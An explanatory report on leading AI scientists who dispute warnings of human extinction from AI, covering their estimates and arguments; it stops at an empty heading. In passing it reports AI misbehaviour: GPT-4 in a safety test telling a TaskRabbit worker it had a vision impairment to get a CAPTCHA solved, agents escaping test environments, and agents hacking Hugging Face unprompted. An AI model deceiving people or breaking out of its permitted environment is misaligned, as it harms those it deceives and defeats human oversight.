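# Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Melanie Mitchell and other senior scientists who reject warnings of human extinction from AI

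## The people on each side and the warnings they dispute

Some of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence think it could wipe out humanity, but others with comparable records publicly say it will not. The best known of these is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most prominent scientists to give the warning. Andrew Ng, Melanie Mitchell and Michael I. Jordan also reject it. In this report, "dissenters" are senior AI scientists who publicly reject the claim that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction. They give different reasons for rejecting it.

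The fear that AI could cause human extinction predates the dispute among these scientists. In the October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball traces it through Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2023, two founders of AI's dominant method began to voice it too.

That method is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by brain cells, that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal numerical settings. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little human input. It might write a program,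 run it, read the error message and try again. Most current agents are language models with tools attached.

The other two terms describe what people fear may result from this. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. European law already includes a version of loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act include unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", along with models that make copies of themselves.

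### The Turing Award and the "godfathers"

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, gave the 2018 A.M. Turing Award jointly to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for work that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). The annual award is the most prestigious prize in computer science, and people often compare it to the Nobel Prize, which has no category for computing. It comes with $1 million from Google, according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. ACM announced the 2018 winners on 27 March 2019, and some press reports date the award to 2019.

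The name "godfathers" stuck partly because neural networks were once so unfashionable. They were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, as Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* recounts. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in AI, had published a book on perceptrons, an early type of neural network. Hinton kept working on neural networks, and LeCun and Bengio joined the effort in the 1980s. GeekWire reported in 2019 that LeCun had done postdoctoral research under Hinton and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Hinton told his university that the prize was a sort of acceptance by computer scientists "that this stuff isn't crazy".

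At the time of the award, some writers already called Hinton the "godfather" of deep learning. Within a week, Vanian (2019) applied the word to all three in *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*. They were later called godfathers of AI as a whole, which is generous, since AI research began decades before their contribution and much of it is unrelated to neural networks. But their standing in the field is not in doubt. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, describes Bengio as the most cited living scientist in any discipline.

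### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but Hinton did not.

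Hinton, then 75, left Google at the start of May after a decade there so that he could speak more freely. In an Associated Press report that Fortune carried on 3 May, he said he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had spent his life working on could reason. The same day, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us", and added, "I'm not sure there is a solution."

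Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic by temperament. His main worry that day was narrower than extinction: that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. His warnings in the spring of 2023 were largely an escalation of concerns he had voiced for years about automated weapons, job losses and biased data.

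By the end of the month both men had signed a starker warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as pandemics and nuclear war are. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, also signed it, but LeCun did not. The statement gives no probability, describes no mechanism and proposes no particular law, which made it easy for people with quite different worries to sign.

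The disagreement among the prizewinners became a public exchange that October. In one week Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng commented on one another's posts and articles. VentureBeat reported a clear division between Hinton and Bengio, who were highly concerned about extinction, and Ng and LeCun, who dismissed the concern as overblown. Hinton and Bengio had just joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio wrote in a Canadian newspaper that the major risks were keeping him up at night. A year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both defended deep learning against critics who said it had "hit a wall". They seem to have stayed on good terms. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

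### The dissenters

LeCun, born in France in 1960, became known for neural networks that recognise images. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and was its chief AI scientist until late 2025. He then started AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as based in Paris and building world models for industry. World models learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and LeCun regards them as a better route to capable machines than language models. When Forlini (2026) asked him about extinction in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said that he was not worried "at all". In the interview itself, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

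Ng is better known to the public as a teacher. He helped start Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, in 2011, and then Coursera, which sells online courses. He now runs DeepLearning.AI, an education company, and writes its newsletter. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who now lead Anthropic and OpenAI, both worked with him early in their careers. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported. He had said much the same to a US Senate forum in December 2023.

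Melanie Mitchell studies AI, cognitive science and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. She has worked in the field for four decades, according to *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), and her best-known book is *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She made her most prominent statement on extinction in June 2023, when she and LeCun argued in the Munk Debate, a public debate held in Toronto, that AI does not pose an existential threat. She is not an optimist about AI, however. Her contributor page at The Yale Review, *Melanie Mitchell*, lists a June 2026 essay whose subtitle refers to "dangerous unknowns" in language models.

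Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and a professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. At 70 he works full-time in Paris at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, where he heads a chair on markets and learning. His complaint began with vocabulary. In 2019, when he published an article arguing that the AI revolution had not happened yet, he already thought the phrase "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) suggested that he found the concept of superintelligence absurd. Jordan replied, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term."

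| Name | Post in late 2026 | View of the extinction warnings | Recent statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus, University of Toronto; left Google in 2023 | Sees a significant risk of human extinction | BBC *Newsnight*, 9 September 2026, in Ball |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal; founder of LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI | "We're racing towards huge dangers" | 24 November 2026, CBS News |
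| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Not worried "at all" | 1 October 2026, Forlini |
| Andrew Ng | DeepLearning.AI | "Much more science fiction than science" | 17 September 2026, Constantin |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Argued in June 2023 that AI is not an existential threat | Essay on language models, 8 June 2026, The Yale Review |
| Michael I. Jordan | Inria, Paris; emeritus, Berkeley | Superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" | 4 October 2026, Cerf |

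### People who fit neither side

Many critics of the warnings do not belong with these four, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, but he also says that AI is already doing harm and carries "many real risks". He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He also expects superintelligent machines to arrive eventually, which sets him apart from Jordan.

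A different group objects that the debate focuses on the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru studied the dangers of large language models before companies turned them into mass-market products, and Gebru's ouster from Google in 2020 became a cause among AI ethics researchers. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics team and lost that job in the aftermath, told the Associated Press in May 2023 that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". (Margaret Mitchell and Melanie Mitchell are different people.) The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", a criticism of AI enthusiasts as well as those who are alarmed by it. These critics would agree with LeCun that the extinction warnings mislead people, but they would disagree with most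 of what he says about the industry.

### September 2026

The argument returned to the front pages on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as writing on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

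According to Constantin, the post reached some 150 million views. The next day Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had given up his equity to leave. Opinions differ on how much his word should count. Ball calls him a junior researcher and finds it odd that one could set off a global argument. Marcus thinks "entry-level" is an absurd description of someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He considers Coxon credible about what Coxon's colleagues believe, but much less so about whether they are right.

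Others soon supported Coxon's claim about his colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hinton told the BBC that this figure was "not unreasonable". Bengio said that scientists inside the laboratories often notice a model's risks months before the public sees the model, according to *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董), a Chinese-language summary of CNBC's coverage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training language models on human feedback, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Days later Amodei published an essay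 asking companies and governments to cooperate on the pace of development, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

The dissenters responded almost as quickly. Ng spoke to Bloomberg TV nine days after the resignation, and interviews with LeCun and Jordan appeared in the first week of October. None of the three conceded anything. Jordan, who had spent years asking people to stop talking about superintelligence, described the summer of 2026 as "totally frustrating".

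## What "existential threat" means and how likely each side thinks it is

An existential threat is something that could kill all humans or leave civilisation permanently unable to recover, even if many people survive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who argued on Bengio's side in the Munk Debate, described a future of the second kind to The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. In it, companies, armies and governments that leave their decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until people are neither in control nor economically useful. Tegmark thought this could well end in extinction, but the disaster would have happened before anyone died. Melanie Mitchell, in the same series of interviews, took the term to mean something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". She believed in neither that outcome nor Tegmark's scenario, but they are different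 events and need not be equally likely.

Most of the argument is about extinction, and even there people run four claims together: that AI could cause extinction, in the sense that nobody can rule it out; that it is likely to do so within decades; that the probability is too high to ignore, whether or not extinction is likely; and that governments and companies should act now. Someone can think extinction possible but far too improbable to bother with, or think it unlikely and still want a law this year, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

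| | AI could cause extinction | Likely within decades | Too probable to ignore | Calls for action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Says 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Yes | Calls catastrophe "a distinct possibility" | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun | Only as an asteroid strike could | No | No | Only ordinary safety engineering |
| Ng | Cannot prove otherwise | No | No | Only study of the risks |
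| Mitchell | Will not predict centuries ahead | No | No | Only regulation of other harms |

Jordan is not in the table because he objects to the concept of superintelligence itself, and that objection is not a yes or no on any of the four.

Hardly anyone denies that AI could possibly cause human extinction. One exception is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whom Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, quotes as saying "there is a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Ng is more careful. He told US senators in 2023 that he could no more prove AI won't kill everyone than prove that Earth's radio signals won't attract murderous aliens. He meant the comparison as a put-down, because he thinks most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and he is right that showing something is possible doesn't show it is likely. Hinton does offer a mechanism.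 Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that an AI pursuing a harmless goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". The dissenters dispute whether capable machines would behave this way.

Hinton and Bengio do not say that extinction is likely in the everyday sense either. Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. Their case for acting does not depend on extinction being likely. Bengio told The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparation takes time and the world had spent decades doing "not much against climate change". In October 2026, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*).

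LeCun's position is less clear-cut than his language suggests. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That same month he told The Hub that chatbots of the existing type would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them bigger brought them to human level, which he did not expect. He also said that if engineers could not make such machines safe, "we're just not going to build it". His confidence therefore rests on predictions about what engineers will discover and what companies will refrain from doing. He had not softened by October 2026, when he said in Seoul that AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, it would be safer to develop than jet aircraft (박지은, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*).

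### The numbers people have given

Ng's estimate is the one with arithmetic behind it. For a Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, worked out the chance of AI taking over and causing human extinction within 100 years. He split the event into three steps:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For example, someone asks it to cut carbon emissions and it decides to remove the people. Ng gave this less than 0.1%.
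2. The other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He gave this less than 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. Again he gave less than 1%.

Multiplying the three gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before going extinct from this cause.

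Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said that he had made debatable assumptions. It covers one scenario and excludes both a terrorist releasing an engineered virus and the kind of gradual handover Tegmark described, although Constantin's article on Ng gives the figure as the odds of AI causing extinction in general. The multiplication is also valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A system that can hide its intentions from every other leading system is probably also unusually good at obtaining weapons, so the last probability ought to be higher once the first two safeguards have failed. If all three probabilities were 10%, the result would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 times Ng's figure.

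A later event also weakens the reasoning behind Ng's first step. He argued that the systems of 2023 already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the attack. This does not refute the 0.1%, because a break-in is far from a plan to exterminate humanity.

In the Munk Debate, LeCun said the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping us out, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. Both remarks come from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a summary by a viewer who admits to being heavily biased towards Tegmark's side. The summary gives no time span. If Tegmark meant a yearly rate, which would suit an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the risk is about one in a million per century, ten times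 Ng's estimate. LeCun's "zero concerns" remark of 1 October 2026 referred to that summer's incidents with rogue agents, which Forlini quotes him as calling "totally preventable", so it is not a newer estimate of the extinction risk.

Hinton's figure has gone up while his timescale has shortened. In 2023 he first spoke of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe, and he raised the figure a year later, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*. In that interview he put the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20%. A month earlier he had told the BBC that 10% within a single decade was not unreasonable. He also said that he used to expect disaster in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less, as 凤凰网科技's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reported. The two estimates are compatible but cover different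 periods, so "Hinton's 10%" is ambiguous without a time frame.

Von Wendt's summary of the debate originally listed Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10 to 50%, which was a mistake. Bengio replied underneath that the range was the probability of superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards. Most of them had little or no exposure to AI safety. The probability of catastrophe can be much lower, since someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of being built, and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it is, would put the probability of catastrophe at 5%.

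Bengio gave the senators no number. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to the same forum as Ng's, he said that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as a distinct possibility, "not a remote one". Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported that by January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his own new research. But by September, 董 reported, he was warning that AI systems already had the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm, and that the risk would grow as they learned to plan further ahead.

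People can use the same words for views that differ as widely as their numerical estimates. In response to the 2023 extinction statement, Ng said he saw no "meaningful risk" of extinction, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. Three years later, Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk", though he was speaking of losing control of AI.

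### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

If Ng is right that the chance is one in 10 million, there is still the question of whether that is small enough to ignore. After the journal *Nature* ran an editorial dismissing fears of AI doomsday, the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm.

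Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as a cautionary example. It exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price wants a much stricter standard for a technology that might threaten everyone, and he borrows one from commercial aviation. Airlines have about three serious accidents a year at 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk we should accept.

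That is also Ng's number. One figure is per flight and the other per century, but Ng could seemingly accept Price's principle and still say that AI just about passes.

The differences between these probabilities are easier to see as expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction gives 800 expected deaths, or eight a year over Ng's century. A 1% chance gives 80 million, and Hinton's 10% gives 800 million. These figures are averages for comparing risks, since in any actual future either everyone dies from this cause or nobody does. They also leave out everyone who would have been born later.

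Ng and LeCun can agree with Hinton about how much human lives matter and still favour opposite policies, because they disagree about how many deaths to expect from AI. Nobody would reorganise an industry to save eight people a year, but it is hard to imagine Ng or LeCun ignoring 80 million deaths. Ng's point that AI could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, also depends on this estimate. If the risk of extinction from AI is one in 10 million, AI has to save only 800 lives to offset the expected deaths, but if the risk is 10%, it has to save 800 million.

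Price also asks whether the dissenters have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. This is a problem for Ng. If he granted a one in 1,000 chance that his reasoning is badly mistaken and the true risk is 1%, that alone would add one in 100,000 to the total, or 80,000 expected deaths. The addition is a hundred times his original estimate. To keep it down to one in 10 million, he would have to be 99.999% sure he had not made that mistake, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a technology over the next century. The argument justifies a higher estimate than Ng's, but not one close to Hinton's.

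A standard objection to taking small probabilities this seriously is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster can outweigh any improbability, then anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough result. Price accepts this in general but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. His reply assumes that the high estimates are sound, which Ng doubts. Ng told the senators that people, including AI scientists, routinely overestimate the odds of rare, vivid disasters.

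### Estimates with no base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. Insurers have one for house fires, but nobody has one for extinction by AI, which has never happened and which no one would survive to record. Averaging many researchers' guesses in a survey does not supply one. *"我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测"，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports Huang's objection that Hinton's 10% estimate has no scientific basis and is a famous man's intuition presented as authoritative. Mitchell declined to give any number in the debate, although von Wendt thought hers would obviously have been lower than LeCun's.

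Hinton concedes much of this. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but in the same interview he said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is not clear what rules out 1%. His comments to the *Guardian* are easier to defend. He said that he was not predicting anything and used the number to convey that the danger is real. Nobody, he said, would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The objection also applies to the other side. Ng's three inputs are guesses, and Huang's zero is the boldest of these estimates because it leaves no room for error.

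Price replies that risk managers rarely have the statistics they would like, and that the *Challenger* engineers correctly predicted a failure without large trials to draw on. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat stronger than it is, as Price partly admits, because those engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and nobody has yet designed a superintelligence. He argues more convincingly that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and refusing to estimate the risk does not remove the choice.

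If a safety rule eliminated the risk of extinction but did as much harm as 8,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying medicines, it would be worth having only when the chance of extinction was above one in a million. That threshold counts only people alive today. A legislator deciding on the rule has to judge which side of one in a million the chance falls on, but does not need to know whether it is 2% or 20%. Mitchell made a similar judgement. She told The Hub that talk of extinction could harm the way people think about AI and even deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. To conclude that the warnings do more harm than good, she needed at least a rough idea of how likely they were to be true.

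## Whether language models can lead to human-level AI

One reason to consider the risk low is that nobody may be building a machine that could threaten humanity. In June 2023 Bengio told The Hub that he had changed his mind about the danger because language models had improved so much from more computing power and data alone. LeCun and Mitchell think these models lack something that more computing power and data will not supply. If they are right, the rapid improvement is poor evidence that superintelligence is near.

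Bengio did not think scale was enough either. He said the models of 2023 lacked some ingredients, which he called System 2, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. He expected researchers to take between a few years and a few decades to find them.

### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It reads all the text so far, picks the next token, adds it to the end and starts again. Engineers call this kind of model autoregressive. LeCun thinks the procedure itself is a dead end, and he explained why in a series of posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* copies out. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer that has gone off course never comes back. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

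(1 − e)^n

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a 1% chance of error per token, which gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. Better training lowers the error rate, but halving it only about doubles the length of answer a model can give with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that engineers would have to give up autoregressive models. In September 2025 he was still telling an audience at New York University that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

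Nobody disputes the algebra in LeCun's argument that a language model's errors compound exponentially. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), the doubtful part is whether errors in a real system are independent of one another and impossible to recover from. LeCun partly conceded this in a 2024 interview, calling independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

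The assumption that errors are permanent is even harder to defend. People make many mistakes in a thousand words and still produce correct documents because they reread and fix them. In the discussion under the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a language model working through a problem in writing can also produce a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of error can therefore fall after rising, which LeCun's formula does not allow. A more recent theoretical paper, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), also derives falling reliability over long outputs, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

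The assumption that errors are independent also fails. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on text from much earlier. The rest are tokens like the "of" in "because of", which a model almost never gets wrong. Suppose that in a 1,000-token answer 90 tokens each carry a 1% risk of error and the others are safe. The chance of a fully correct answer is then 40%, about 9,000 times higher than LeCun's formula gives. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark, so the 40% illustrates how much the assumption matters but does not estimate any real system's reliability.

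Another commenter under the same post made a better argument for LeCun's position than LeCun had. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which contains few examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes peculiar to models. Once a model makes such a mistake, it is in a situation that its training did not cover, so it is likely to make another. The commenter predicted that models would do much worse at scientific papers than at forum posts, because scientists do most of the thinking behind a paper in private.

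In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long language models could carry out a simple task without error. They gave the models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without writing out any working, even the best model's chance of still being correct fell below 50% within 15 turns.

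They then inserted false totals into the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models because it assumes that e stays constant, whereas e rose in the experiment.

But the effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, could not manage four steps in a single turn without working them out in writing. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed over 2,100. All of these models are autoregressive, so writing one token at a time did not cause the failures.

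Sinha and colleagues also showed that LeCun's formula, which he used to argue that long answers are hopeless, implies large gains from small improvements in accuracy. Even if errors are independent and permanent, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps before its chance of a perfect record falls to 50%. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% looks negligible on a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

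### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's second argument is that a system trained only on written data would never reach human level, because text leaves out too much. He made the claim in a recent interview and backed it with a simple calculation, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported. In July he had told a Paris conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

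A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 100 trillion bytes through the eyes. That is about as much raw data as 30 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

The amount of raw data is a poor measure of learning, however, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind receive almost none of those 100 trillion bytes and still grow up to be intelligent, so if text lacks something essential, it is probably something other than the quantity of visual data. It could be touch, or the chance to act and learn from the results. The claim about text also applies to fewer and fewer systems, because the leading models now learn from images as well.

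LeCun's examples are more persuasive than his arithmetic. In Seoul in October, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere without help. He said that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world does not. His explanation is that predicting the next token works well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but most of the world is less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

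LeCun's proposed remedy is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of its surroundings. A robot with a good world model could use it to plan. Asked to clear a table, the robot would predict that lifting a plate with a glass still on it would make the glass fall, and would then test other actions in the model. It would act only once it had found a sequence of actions predicted to clear the table without breaking the glass.

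The difficulty is choosing what to predict. A system that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes computation on details nobody can predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun favours a design that avoids this, called a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system compresses the video into a list of numbers, ideally keeping the position of the glass and dropping the leaves, and another part predicts the next list. Training has to prevent the system from compressing every scene to the same list, which would make every prediction trivially correct. AMI Labs is developing world models of this kind, and Dina reports that LeCun raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

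Whether language models have any world model is a separate question. The Decoder reported a debate in which the physicist Adam Brown argued that a simple training rule can produce complicated abilities at a large enough scale, as natural selection did. He cited models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied that the models have superhuman knowledge in text form but do not understand physical reality.

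LeCun also says that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions to act well in "the real world or the digital world". Agents built on language models already act in the digital world, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had to find their way through a system defended against intruders. Either these models can predict the effects of their actions on computers fairly well, or an agent can do a lot without such predictions. Neither possibility supports the argument that language models are harmless, though robots could remain clumsy in either case.

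### Mitchell's fallacies and the worker GPT-4 "hired"

Mitchell's doubts are older and do not depend on how a model produces words. In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she asked why AI researchers had so often predicted human-level machines within a few decades and been wrong. She blamed four fallacies:

- Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell repeated an old joke that this is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards landing on the moon.
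- They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and likewise for what is hard. Often the reverse is true, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s.
- They describe programs with words such as "understand" and "goal", and then believe their own descriptions.
- They think of intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain, when much of it may depend on having a body.

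Five years later, the point about easy and hard tasks holds up very well, and LeCun practically restated it in Seoul. The monkey joke holds up less well. Language models began as programs for predicting text and went on to write software and prove theorems, so in their case a narrow task did lead to much more general abilities. The four fallacies are reasons to distrust confident forecasts that human-level AI is coming soon, not arguments that it is impossible. A forecaster who avoided all four could still expect it soon on other evidence.

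Before the Munk Debate, Mitchell stressed the body's role in learning. She told The Hub that people poke and push at the world from infancy, and so learn things about objects and other people that nobody writes down. Language models only receive text, and she did not think they could have that kind of knowledge.

She also showed how a story about AI can become exaggerated as it is retold. In March 2023, newspapers and websites reported that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to him. A typical headline was Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*. The story came from a safety test that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran before GPT-4's release. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and it turned to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot,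 GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

Mitchell investigated and told The Hub that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web, and that a person had typed everything in for it and suggested TaskRabbit. The testers' documents support much of this. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, they had given GPT-4 the details of a debit card with $250 on it and the task of getting someone to open an account at a CAPTCHA-solving service. But the Alignment Research Center's record shows that GPT-4 did more than answer questions, issuing the browser commands one by one and writing the advertisement, which offered $20 for the job.

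Mitchell was right about the hiring, and readers who pictured a program roaming the internet were wrong. But she was less right to treat the lie as part of the same exaggeration, because nobody told GPT-4 to claim that it could not see well, though the testers had set up nearly everything else. The story was weak evidence that AI could act alone in 2023, but reasonable evidence that a model would deceive someone when deception helped with a task. Much better examples of AI acting alone have appeared since the summer of 2026.

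### Copyable minds and the meaning of "more intelligent"

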